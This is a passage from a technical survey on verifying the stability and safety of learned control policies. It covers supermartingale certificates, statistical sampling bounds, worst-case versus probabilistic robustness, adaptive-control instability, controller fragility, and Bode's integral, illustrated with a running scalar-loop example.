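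This condition also limits how long the loop takes to settle. V cannot go below zero and decreases by at least ε per step on average, so the expected number of steps to reach the target set is at most V(x(0))/ε. If V starts at 3 and ε is 0.05, the expected number of steps is at most 60, and the chance of needing 600 or more is at most 10%. Older stochastic Lyapunov functions give no such limit, and they must equal zero throughout the target set, which is hard to achieve with a trained network.

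If the state can never leave the target set once inside, the loop settles there with probability 1. Lechner and colleagues assume this property, so an engineer has to prove it separately.

Verifying V is harder than in the deterministic case because there is no formula for the expected value of a network's output. Averaging over random samples would give only an estimate. Lechner and colleagues instead divide the range of the noise into cells, bound V over each cell with interval arithmetic, and combine the bounds according to the cells' probabilities. They do this at every point on a grid of states. To cover the states between grid points, they require an extra decrease in V, proportional to the grid spacing and to a constant computed from the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the plant. With 100 grid points along each axis, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points and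 one with six needs a trillion.

They proved stability for an inverted pendulum and for a linear plant with limited actions. Both systems had two states and random disturbances of limited size. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

A year later, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added the 1-to-100 argument, so that one function could show that the state reaches a target and avoids unsafe states on the way. For a required probability p, V must meet three conditions besides being non-negative:

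- It is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 - p) at every unsafe state, which is 100 when p is 99%.
- Outside the target, it falls by at least a fixed amount on average wherever it is no higher than 1/(1 - p).

The first two conditions limit the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The third ensures a run cannot stay forever between the target and the danger level.

The table gives the highest probabilities that Žikelić and colleagues could verify, with a limit of three hours per attempt. For comparison, they also trained V to prove only that the state reaches the target, then calculated what the result implied about safety.

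| Task | V trained for reaching and avoiding | V trained for reaching only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant with limited actions | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering around two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

The next experiment used policies that had received a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear plant and 80.9% for the obstacles, but it still found no certificate for the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the linear plant's figure in the first experiment, so these percentages partly reflect how well a particular training run went.

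Even the best of these results allows a failure in one run out of thirty. To certify a failure chance of one in a million, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, which raises its Lipschitz constant and requires a much finer grid. The logarithm of V only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on Žikelić and colleagues' certificates by using networks that represent this logarithm.

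Long tasks raise a similar difficulty, which *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) addresses by combining policies for parts of a task. The probabilities multiply, so if three successive stages each succeed with at least 97% probability from every state in which the previous stage can end, the whole task succeeds with at least 91% probability.

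A reach-avoid certificate covers a run only until the state first reaches the target. It does not cover stability after that unless the state cannot leave the target.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) links supermartingale certificates to the estimates of future reward that reinforcement learning already produces. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with random plants whose transition probabilities depend on parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking a certificate while the system runs.

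### Bounds on the expected reward

The same kind of function can bound a policy's expected total reward. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for a function h such that the reward for the current step plus the expected next value of h is at most the current value of h. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total reward is at most the starting value of h minus the lowest possible value of h when the episode ends. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

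In the scalar loop with ignored commands, suppose the reward at each step is -x². The function h = -1.585x² satisfies both inequalities with equality, since -x² - 1.585 × 0.369x² = -1.585x². The expected total reward starting from x = 1 is therefore -1.585, compared with -1.333 when the actuator always responds.

Zhi and colleagues trained networks to serve as h for Cartpole, which has four state variables, and for three tasks with two, with random noise on the policy's observations. They plot results for Cartpole and one of the smaller tasks, and in both the bounds enclosed the average reward from 200 simulated episodes at each starting state. With the same initial grid spacing, checking an upper bound took 9 to 17 times as long for Cartpole as for that smaller task, depending on the type of noise and how the policy was trained.

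Zhi and colleagues' check computes an upper bound by using the largest possible reward at every step, and a lower bound by using the smallest. This doesn't loosen the bounds when every step earns the same reward, but they can be loose when rewards vary. The theorem also requires that episodes end after a finite number of steps on average, so it does not cover a control loop that should run indefinitely. When the total reward is the number of steps before a failure, however, their bound on the chance of a low total also bounds the chance of an early failure.

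### The probability of instability

Sampling requires only a way to run the loop under random conditions, while a supermartingale proof requires equations for the plant and a known distribution for the noise. Robert Stengel and Laura Ray made the probability of instability a standard measure of robustness for linear loops in their 1991 paper *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Time-Invariant Control Systems*. They defined it as the chance that at least one eigenvalue of the closed loop is unstable when the uncertain parameters follow a stated distribution. To estimate it by sampling, an engineer draws many sets of parameters, computes the eigenvalues for each set, and finds the fraction of sets with at least one unstable eigenvalue.

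In the scalar loop, suppose each motor has a constant strength b, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. The loop is unstable if b is below 0.29 or above 3.14. One step of delay lowers the upper limit to 1.43. The probability of instability is the area under the normal curve outside these limits.

| Standard deviation of b | Without delay | With one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 in 10 trillion | 9 in a million |
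| 0.2 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 8.5% |

When there is no delay, tripling the standard deviation multiplies the risk by almost 20 billion. But standard deviations are hard to measure. The three motors in the earlier example, with strengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, have a sample standard deviation of 0.25. If the strengths are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.13 to 1.6, which is far too wide to tell which row of the table applies.

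It also matters whether the probability refers to the fraction of loops that are unstable or to the chance that any one loop diverges on a given run. If 0.9% of motors are too weak, the loops with those motors diverge every time and the others never do. If the actuators instead ignore commands at random, every loop has the same small risk of diverging on every run.

### What a series of successful runs proves

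Suppose a policy passes N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability were ε, the chance of this would be (1 - ε)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = 1 - 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. Any higher failure probability would have produced a failure in the tests with a probability above 95%. The tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 3/N. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs. If each run lasts a minute, one robot would need 5.7 years of continuous testing.

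Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra runs. With no failures in N runs, the limit is 3/N at 95% confidence and 6.9/N at 99.9%, so keeping the same limit takes about 2.3 times as many runs. A single failure raises the limit at 95% confidence to 4.7/N.

For vehicles, the amount of testing required quickly becomes impractical. Suppose human drivers have one fatal accident per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before its developers could claim, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If they changed the policy during testing, the miles driven before the change would not count as tests of the new policy.

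The sample size in the formula is the number of independent runs. If the uncertain quantity, such as a motor's strength, stays the same throughout each run, then ten long runs count as ten tests, even if they contain a million steps in total.

*Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) applied sampling to DEMETER, a French research satellite with four long, flexible appendages. Gravity prevents engineers from measuring its inertia and the appendages' vibrations precisely on the ground. The model allows the main inertia values to be off by 30% and the vibration frequencies to vary by a factor of three. The researchers aimed for a design with at most a 10% chance of breaking a requirement, with 99.9999999% confidence.

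Even with such high confidence, the claim allows up to one satellite in ten to break a requirement. 197 successful samples would be enough to support the claim for a finished controller. Designing a controller from the samples generally takes more, because the optimisation fits the controller to those samples.

Sampling has a large advantage over a grid, because testing a fixed policy takes the same number of samples for 300 uncertain parameters as for three. But as Chamanbaz and colleagues point out, a policy that passes the test may still fail for a small set of parameter values.

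### Policies for unseen environments

Scenario optimisation extends this calculation from passing a test to meeting a performance level. The engineer takes the worst performance among N sampled environments as the guaranteed level, then bounds the chance that a new environment will give a worse one. With confidence 1 - η, that chance is at most ε = 1 - η^(1/N). The reasoning is the same, with "worse than every sample" in place of "failure".

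In practice, nobody knows a policy's exact success rate even in a sampled environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, allow for both kinds of uncertainty. In their main example, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind whose strength and direction differ from one environment to the next. The procedure has four steps:

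1. Draw 600 environments. Use half to train the policy and keep the other half for verification.
2. In each verification environment, record up to a million runs and calculate an interval for the probability of every possible move.
3. Find the policy's worst success rate for any probabilities within those intervals. This is a valid lower bound for the environment with a confidence of 99.99%.
4. Take the lowest of the 300 bounds, and calculate the risk that a new environment falls below it. The calculation allows for the possibility that a few of the bounds are wrong.

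The result was a guaranteed success rate of 71%. With 99% confidence, the risk that a new environment would give a lower rate was at most 2.7%. Among 1,000 new environments, 0.3% gave a lower rate. If the success rates had been known exactly, 300 environments would have been enough to bound the risk at 1.5%. The other 1.2 percentage points come from having to estimate the success rates.

An engineer can also leave out the worst few environments. This may improve the guaranteed performance, but it raises the risk bound. For the drone, leaving out five environments raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and leaving out ten raised it to 7.5%.

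The 2.7% is a bound on the chance that a new environment doesn't meet the guarantee, not on the drone's chance of crashing or missing the target. Even in an environment that meets the guarantee, the drone may fail in up to 29% of its flights. Its overall success rate for a flight in a new environment is therefore at least 0.973 × 0.71, or 69%. Verification alone took up to 300 million runs. That is feasible in a simulator, but Schnitzer and colleagues compare sampling an environment to taking the drone outside on a new day.

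Conformal methods can also give limits for complete runs. Suppose an engineer records the largest deviation from the target in each of 999 independent runs. By the ranking argument used earlier to size uncertainty sets, the largest deviation in the next run has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding all 999. This figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have collected. There is up to a 37% chance of collecting a set for which the true risk is above 0.1%. The 3/N formula gives a higher limit, 0.3%, because that limit holds for 95% of such sets rather than on average.

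### Looking for rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing conditions from a distribution in which the loop often fails. To correct for this, it weights each failure by the probability density of its conditions in reality divided by their density in the test distribution. Successful runs count as zero, and the average over all runs is the estimated failure probability.

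When b has a standard deviation of 0.1, the scalar loop without delay has a 5 in 10 trillion probability of instability, so ordinary sampling would almost never find an unstable motor. If the engineer instead draws b from a normal distribution centred on the stability limit of 0.29, about half the draws are unstable. The engineer can then estimate the true probability from a thousand draws with a standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 200 trillion draws for the same accuracy.

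The estimate can be badly wrong if the loop also fails at values that the sampling rarely draws. Suppose the engineer uses the same method with a standard deviation of 0.2, unaware that the real loop has one step of delay. Draws centred on 0.29 almost never exceed 1.43, so they miss the motors that are strong enough to make the loop unstable. The estimate is about 0.02%, with an apparent relative standard error of 6%, while the true probability is 1.6%. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the thousand results, because the error calculation uses only the failures that the sampling found. Mixing in draws from the original distribution would help, since about one in sixty of those would be unstable.

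Adaptive stress testing looks for failures in a simulator by using reinforcement learning or a tree search to choose the disturbances. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The reward is higher for sequences of disturbances that cause a failure and are likely to occur in operation, so the method can find a plausible failure far sooner than random testing.

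But the probability of the most likely failure sequence can be far lower than the total probability of failure. If a crash can happen through 10,000 different sequences, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of a crash is 1%. A search that finds no failure also does not bound the risk, because its runs are not independent samples of the operating conditions.

### When the tests differ from operation

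All these sampling guarantees assume that the test conditions come from the same distribution as the operating conditions or, for importance sampling, that the engineer knows the operating distribution well enough to correct for the difference. Three million successful simulator runs bound the risk in the simulator, but they bound the risk on the road only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the conditions on the road and the responses to them.

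When an uncertainty set has many dimensions, drawing conditions uniformly from it tests almost only large errors, even though engineers try to build models whose errors are small. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2007) considers an uncertain 5-by-5 matrix of complex numbers, which has 50 dimensions. In a ball with that many dimensions, 1 - 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius.

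This can distort the estimate in either direction. A policy that fails only when the error exceeds 90% of its maximum size would fail 99.5% of the tests, while one that fails only when the error is less than half its maximum size would fail about one test in a quadrillion. Chen and colleagues propose drawing the size of the error uniformly and its direction separately, in which case the two policies would fail 10% and 50% of the tests.

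They also prove a guarantee for an engineer who does not know the true distribution of errors. It assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction and that larger errors are never more likely than smaller ones. The engineer calculates the success rate under the sampling method for every maximum error size up to the chosen limit and takes the lowest. The true success rate is at least this high for every distribution that meets those assumptions.

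If the distribution of conditions in operation differs from that in the tests by a limited amount, the bound weakens in proportion. For example, if no condition is more than ten times as likely in operation as in the tests, the risk in operation is at most ten times the risk in the tests. The bound does not cover conditions that never occurred in the tests.

Suppose an engineer tests 3,000 motors from one supplier in the scalar loop without delay and finds no instability. The engineer can then say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. The company then switches to a supplier whose motors have the same average strength but a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1. About 86 of every 10,000 new motors will produce unstable loops, compared with at most ten under the old bound. Testing another million motors from the first supplier would have tightened the bound, putting it even further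 below the risk with the new motors.

Measuring the motors on delivery would reveal the change before any loop diverged. About one in eleven new motors has a strength below 0.6, compared with one in 30,000 old ones.

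## How far a certificate lowers the risk of instability

A certificate shows that a control policy is stable under a certain set of conditions. To work out what this implies about the risk of instability, an engineer has to know the probability that real conditions will fall outside that set. If the model and the proof are correct, the risk is no higher than this probability and may be far lower. If either is wrong, the risk could be higher.

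### The basic bound

Suppose the model has the right form and the proof is sound. The loop can then be unstable only when the real conditions lie outside the certified set, so

P(unstable) ≤ P(outside the set).

The conditions include everything that the certificate limits, such as plant parameters, disturbances, delays and the starting state.

For the scalar loop with u = -0.7x, take the certificate for b between 0.5 and 1.5. If motor strengths are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, then 1.2% of motors fall outside that range, so at most 1.2% of loops are unstable. The true figure is 0.02%, because the loop stays stable down to b = 0.29. The exact relation is

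P(unstable) = P(outside the set) × P(unstable, given outside).

The bound replaces the last factor with 1, and here that factor is only 1.4%.

Now suppose the engineer has overlooked one step of delay. The loop becomes unstable above b = 1.43, which is inside the certified range, and 1.6% of loops are unstable. The 1.2% bound is false. To allow for such mistakes, one adds a term for each assumption that could fail:

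P(unstable) ≤ P(outside the set) + P(model has the wrong form) + P(proof is wrong).

Every unstable loop involves at least one of these mistakes, so the sum of their probabilities is an upper bound on the risk of instability, even if the mistakes are related. If the certificate allows some failures inside the set, as a supermartingale proof with a 1% limit does, the sum must also include that limit.

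Uncertainty sets with five scale factors fitted to 500 recorded runs miss at most 1% of new runs on average, according to Lützow and colleagues' coverage formula. A certificate for those sets therefore supports a claim of about 1% risk of instability per run. Claiming a risk of one in a million would take five million runs, or an assumption about rare conditions that 500 runs cannot test.

The risk bound also depends on the length of the run. On the KUKA robot, about 2% of unseen half-second windows fell outside the fitted sets. A minute contains 120 such windows, and adding up 2% for each bounds the chance that at least one falls outside at 240%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. The recordings therefore have to be as long as the operation that the claim covers.

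The verifier's record is some evidence of whether the proof is correct. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the 2025 competition, with no wrong answers listed. Even if every error had been found and the problems resembled the one at hand, that record alone would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

No such count exists for the form of the model. An engineer who is 99% sure that the model omits nothing important cannot use the certificate alone to claim a risk below 1%, even if conditions leave the certified set only once in a billion runs. The engineer can reduce this term by working out what would happen if the model were wrong in a particular way. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an overlooked step of delay makes only 9 loops in a million unstable.

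The computer that runs the policy can also fail. In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture (printed as Stein, 2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per operating hour. Aircraft therefore carry several copies of the control hardware and use the majority output. If each of three copies independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that two or more fail is about 3 in 100 million. Majority voting doesn't protect against a design error that all the copies share.

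A certificate can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose it covers 99% of operating conditions, so the engineer can draw test conditions only from the remaining 1%. If 3,000 such tests all succeed, the failure probability under those remaining conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the total risk is below 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. Without the certificate, the same claim would take about 300,000 successful tests. This reduction depends on the model having the right form, since the conditions the certificate covers are no longer tested.

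### A certified controller that fails more often

It is tempting to use certified sets to choose between controllers, on the assumption that the one with the larger set is safer. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, constructed an example in which this goes wrong. The plant is

dx/dt = px + qu,

or q/(s - p) as a transfer function. Both parameters are uncertain. They are independent and normally distributed, p with mean -10 and standard deviation 10, and q with mean 20 and standard deviation 5.

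Controller A is 30/(s + 10), which smooths the measurement before acting on it. The closed loop's characteristic polynomial is s² + (10 - p)s + (30q - 10p), and the loop is stable when both coefficients are positive:

p < 10 and p < 3q.

Controller B is a plain gain of 2, so u = -2x. The loop becomes dx/dt = (p - 2q)x, which is stable when p < 2q.

A worst-case analysis puts a square box around the mean, with p and q each allowed to deviate by up to r. The most dangerous corner has the largest p and the smallest q, so p = -10 + r and q = 20 - r. Putting these values into the conditions gives the margins:

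- For A, -10 + r < 3(20 - r), so r can go up to 17.5. (The condition p < 10 would allow 20.)
- For B, -10 + r < 2(20 - r), so r can go up to 16.7.

A is therefore certified for a box of radius 17, but B is not, because it fails in a triangle at the corner, near p = 7 and q = 3. The triangle makes up 0.02% of the box's area.

Controller A is unstable whenever p exceeds 10, which is two standard deviations above its mean, and the probability of this is 2.3%. B is unstable when 2q - p falls below zero. That quantity has mean 50 and standard deviation √(100 + 100), or 14.1, so zero is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of instability is 0.02%. A is 112 times as likely to be unstable as B, even though A is the certified controller. In a second example with different numbers, Chen and colleagues found a ratio of 22,000.

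The basic upper bound on the risk of instability is the probability of leaving the largest box certified for the controller, which is 8.1% for A and 9.6% for B. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the controllers in the wrong order, because A's actual risk is higher than B's.

The problem is clearest with the common box of radius 17. The conditions fall outside it 9% of the time, and when they do, A is unstable in about a quarter of cases and B in about one in 400. B has no certificate because of a corner where the conditions fall only about 7 times in 10 million. The box is equally wide in both directions although p varies twice as much as q, so it extends 3.4 standard deviations in q but only 1.7 in p. It therefore leaves out the large values of p that make A unstable.

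### The dispute between worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Chen and colleagues argue from this that a worst-case guarantee has a hidden risk, because the set may omit conditions that occur, and that a design that openly accepts a small risk can be safer. They prove that for any linear controller of the usual form that stabilises such a plant over a finite range of parameters, some values outside the range make the loop unstable. In the scalar loop, b = 0 is such a value, since no policy can stabilise a plant that does not respond to it. One of their examples is a tank that drains through an outlet. Its linearised equation has a coefficient inversely proportional to the square root of the liquid's depth. This coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so no finite interval contains its values for every depth.

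So the "worst case" is sometimes the worst one for which engineers can find a controller. That is hard to dispute, but an engineer who prefers worst-case methods has several good replies to the rest of the argument.

The shape of the set was a choice. If the engineer measures each deviation in standard deviations, the ranking comes out right, and an ellipse does better still for B:

| Certified set | Bound on A's risk | Bound on B's risk |
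|---|---|---|
| Square box, equal width in p and q | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Box scaled by the standard deviations | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Ellipse scaled by the standard deviations | 13.5% | 0.19% |
| True probability of instability | 2.3% | 0.02% |

Worst-case proofs certify all three kinds of set. One could certify B on the whole half-plane where p < 2q, and the bound would then equal the true risk. The example is evidence against choosing a set without regard to the distribution, much more than against worst-case proof itself.

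The distribution is also often a guess, particularly in its tails. If p and q were spread evenly over the box of radius 17, A would never be unstable and B would be unstable 0.02% of the time, so the ranking would reverse. If we know only the means and standard deviations, and that p and q are uncorrelated, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality limits B's risk to 7.4%, about 360 times the figure for normal distributions, while A's risk could be 20% or more. The assumption of independence matters less here. If p and q remained normal but always moved in exactly opposite directions, B's risk would rise to 0.6%, still about a quarter of A's.

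An adversary who can choose any conditions in the box will choose the corner where B fails, so B is not safe from attack just because those conditions rarely occur naturally.

Probabilistic measures can depend just as sharply on the assumed set. In their statistical theory of uncertain systems, Chen and colleagues consider a 50-dimensional uncertainty and a loop that violates its requirement when the error is between 50% and 55% of its maximum size. If the analyst samples errors uniformly from a ball that stops at 50%, every sample passes. If the ball extends to 55%, fewer than 1% pass, because more than 99% of its volume is in the region where the loop violates its requirement. With their alternative, which draws the size of the error uniformly, 91% of samples from the larger ball pass.

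The example proves that a controller certified on a larger set can be far more likely to fail, but not that this is common. Chen and colleagues chose the plants and controllers, and they only postulate that what happens in a simple loop is likely in complicated ones. In their general argument, they also assume that a worst-case controller will fail in most conditions outside its set, but in their main example controller A remains stable in about three-quarters of them. The example still suggests a simple precaution, which is to work out which conditions lie just outside each set, and how often they occur, before preferring the controller with the larger margin.

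### Adaptive controllers with stability proofs

In the example above, both controllers met or nearly met their design conditions, and the problem was in the first term of the bound. The best-known example of a problem in the second term, which covers the form of the model, comes from adaptive control.

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. The scalar loop can show why this is dangerous. Suppose u = -kx, where k starts at 0.7 and the controller raises it by 0.1x² at each step, so the gain keeps growing as long as x is nonzero. With b = 1 and no disturbance, a state that starts at 1 goes to zero and k settles at about 0.83.

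Adding a constant disturbance of 0.1 keeps the state from reaching zero. The state stays near 0.1/(k - 0.2), so k keeps rising. The loop is stable only for k below 2.2, and k reaches that limit after about 2,600 steps, after which the state diverges. Until then, the deviation shrinks as k grows, so the controller appears to be improving. If the loop also has one step of delay, the limit on k is 1, and k reaches it after only about 130 steps.

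Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the adaptive algorithms of the day could become unstable when the model omitted some of the plant's dynamics. The algorithms' stability proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's order, meaning its number of state variables. They found that the error equations contain two operators with infinite gain. As a result, a sine wave of the wrong frequency in the command, or a persistent disturbance at the output, even a constant one, could increase the loop gain without limit until it excited the omitted dynamics.

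Their standard example looks harmless. The designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), and with this model any positive feedback gain gives a stable loop. The real plant has an extra factor,

229/(s² + 30s + 229),

which is heavily damped and close to 1 for slow signals. Under a fixed gain k, the characteristic polynomial becomes s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k. It is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k has to stay below about 17. A fixed gain of 1 or 2 would be nowhere near the limit. The adaptive controller had no reason to stop there, because in its model the limit did not exist.

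The result was controversial. According to an editor's note, it had "spurred much discussion" for years, and the journal printed a commentary by Karl Åström with the paper. Researchers then modified the algorithms. Slides on the field's history from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) date the discovery of the problem to around 1980 and show a series of robust modifications after it. Guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive systems appear only in the last part of the timeline. One remedy is to keep the gains within a fixed range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version of this, called projection, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured.

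In the scalar loop, capping k at 0.9 would prevent the divergence, with or without the delay, as long as b is 1. But with the delay and k at the cap, the loop becomes unstable if b rises above 1.11. A policy that keeps learning in operation is an adaptive controller too, and a certificate for its initial weights does not cover the weights it learns later.

### Robust controllers with fragile coefficients

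Robust design methods normally allow for errors in the plant but assume that the controller is exact. In practice, engineers round its coefficients, build it from imperfect components or retune it on site. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) examined controllers that others had designed with the leading optimal and robust methods, including the structured singular value μ. They reported that vanishingly small changes in the controllers' coefficients made the loops unstable.

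The dispute began at once, and Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?" [with reply]* set out both sides. Makila objected that the problem was well known and could be cured by changing either the optimisation criterion or the implementation, and that the examples were badly chosen. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point. In *Fragility and robustness*, a case study of a paper machine, Paattilammi and Makila (1999) traced fragility to a careless choice of the criterion and of how the controller is realised.

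*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) rechecked Keel and Bhattacharyya's figures. In the most alarming example, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension could supposedly tolerate a change of only 0.000000000000146% in its coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured the smallest destabilising change as the length of a vector, then divided it by the length of the vector of all the coefficients. The coefficients range from about 1,500 to about 8 × 10¹⁷. The destabilising change they found lowers the coefficient of about 1,500 by 80%, which is tiny relative to 8 × 10¹⁷. When Moreira and Basilio instead let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%.

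This doesn't dispose of every example. In the first one, the plant is

(s - 1)/((s - 2)(s + 1)),

and the designers maximised the upper gain margin alone. The resulting controller lets the gain rise by a factor of 3.5, but a loss of 0.08% makes the loop unstable. Under the fairer measure, its coefficients tolerate changes of only 0.04%. The fragility is real, and Moreira and Basilio blame the criterion. Raising the upper margin for this plant moves the loop's frequency response towards the critical point from the other side, so the lower margin disappears.

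Minimising the peak of S = 1/(1 + L), the sensitivity to disturbances, then produced a new controller that tolerates changes of 14% in its coefficients and gains between 0.75 and 1.5 times the nominal value. Its phase margin is 19 degrees, well below the customary 45.

No linear controller can get the peak of S below 3 for this plant. The plant's transfer function is zero at s = 1, which forces S to be 1 there, and infinite at s = 2, which forces S to be 0 there. By a standard theorem on complex functions, |S| must then reach at least (2 + 1)/(2 - 1) = 3 at some frequency. Moreira and Basilio's margins are exactly those that a peak of 3 guarantees. The bad criterion caused the extreme fragility, but the fragility that remains after correcting it is a property of the plant.

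### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers at Bell Labs, found a more general limit of this kind. In continuous time it reads

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The right side is zero if the plant and the controller are each stable on their own. The formula holds for every linear controller that stabilises the loop, provided that the plant and the controller both have finite bandwidth.

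Feedback suppresses disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1, which makes the logarithm negative, and amplifies them where |S| is above 1. Where it amplifies them, the loop is also closer to the critical point, so a smaller modelling error can destabilise it. The integral fixes the total of the logarithm over all frequencies, so more suppression at some frequencies has to be offset at others. Stein compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. The total is higher for an unstable plant, so the same amount of suppression requires more amplification elsewhere.

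For any stable linear policy that stabilises the scalar loop, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is ln 1.2, where S is the sensitivity, so reducing |S| at some frequencies increases it at others. With u = -kx, the sensitivity to a constant disturbance is 0.2/(k - 0.2), and the sensitivity to one that changes sign at every step is 2.2/(2.2 - k). Raising k from 0.7 to 1 reduces the first from 0.4 to 0.25 and increases the second from 1.47 to 1.83.

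The loop is stable for b between 0.2/k and 2.2/k. Changing k moves both limits but keeps the upper one 11 times the lower. If b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, raising k from 0.7 to 1 cuts the probability of instability from 0.9% to 0.4%, because weak motors (low b) are the main danger. A designer who certifies only against weak motors will therefore prefer k = 1. But with one step of delay, the same change raises the probability of instability from 8.5% to about 50%.

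Real hardware has an available bandwidth, above which structures flex, computers are too slow and nobody can predict the response closely. A controller's reductions in sensitivity, and the increases that come with them, must therefore all occur below that limit. Theorists sometimes argue that the increases can be spread so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that they do no harm, but Stein answers that this would require an accurate model of the loop over that whole range.

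He applies this to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, its pitch diverges with an unstable pole at 6 radians per second. Its flexing fuselage and its computers limit the available bandwidth to about 40. Suppose the designer wants S to be small at low frequencies, rising in a straight line up to 3 radians per second and then staying flat at a level s up to 40. Integrating that shape and setting the result equal to 6π gives

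ln s = (6π + 3)/40 = 0.55,

so s is about 1.7. A peak of that size guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees. The best that Stein's own design of this shape achieved was 35, and the military specification required 45.

Several design teams using automated synthesis tools discovered the problem late. None found an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption from the specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. An engineer can check this with a few lines of calculation before training or certifying anything, because the check needs no controller. It applies to a neural policy near an operating point, where the policy behaves almost linearly.

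An unstable linear plant with a bounded actuator can be stabilized only locally, as the scalar loop was between -5 and 5. A limit on how fast the actuator can move has the same effect. In Stein's simulations of the X-29 with such a rate limit, the aircraft responded normally to moderate commands but diverged after a slightly larger one. A prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, also unstable by design, crashed on landing in February 1989. The official conclusions were not yet out when Stein spoke, but press reports attributed the crash to the control laws' behaviour when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. For such a plant, the risk bound should include the probability that a command or a gust carries the state out of the certified region, however good the margins are near the target.

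### Failure rates of certified and uncertified policies

Whether certified policies fail less often remains an empirical question. Studies of learned controllers more often report rewards, certified areas or computing times than failure rates.

The tests by Donti and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Policies with the correcting layer stayed stable on all five plants, as the proof guarantees, while ordinary policies became unstable on three. But the disturbances came from inside the set the layer was designed for, so the tests could not measure how often the policies fail outside it, which is where controllers A and B differed. Without the proof, 50 independent runs with no failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 5.8%.

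Schnitzer and colleagues bounded the share of substandard environments for their simulated drone at 2.7%. The bound held, but it was about nine times the share they observed. The sampled environments and the new ones came from the same simulator, so the comparison does not test whether the model has the right form.

Hardware comparisons require many runs because the failures of interest are rare. If an uncertified policy fails in 0.1% of runs and a certified one in 0.01%, 10,000 runs of each will produce about ten failures for the uncertified policy and one for the certified policy. A useful trial would draw its conditions from actual operation, record which conditions fall outside the certified set, and count the failures there separately. It would also have to give both policies the same task and similar rewards, because a cautious policy may fail less often for reasons unrelated to its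 certificate.

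## Checking a certificate and keeping it valid in operation

Someone deciding whether to accept a certificate can save work by first checking in the code that the certified policy is the one that will run. If it isn't, nothing else in the certificate matters. They can then check the model, the treatment of time, the states that the proof leaves out, and finally the proof itself.

### The deployed code

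A proof about a neural policy usually starts from a file of weights exported from the training software. The program that runs on the machine may also rescale the measurements, filter them, clip the action or store the weights with fewer digits. Suppose the program for the scalar loop divides each measurement by 10, but the verified file omits that step. The real action is -0.07x, so the factor is 1.13 and the loop diverges, although the proof for u = -0.7x is correct.

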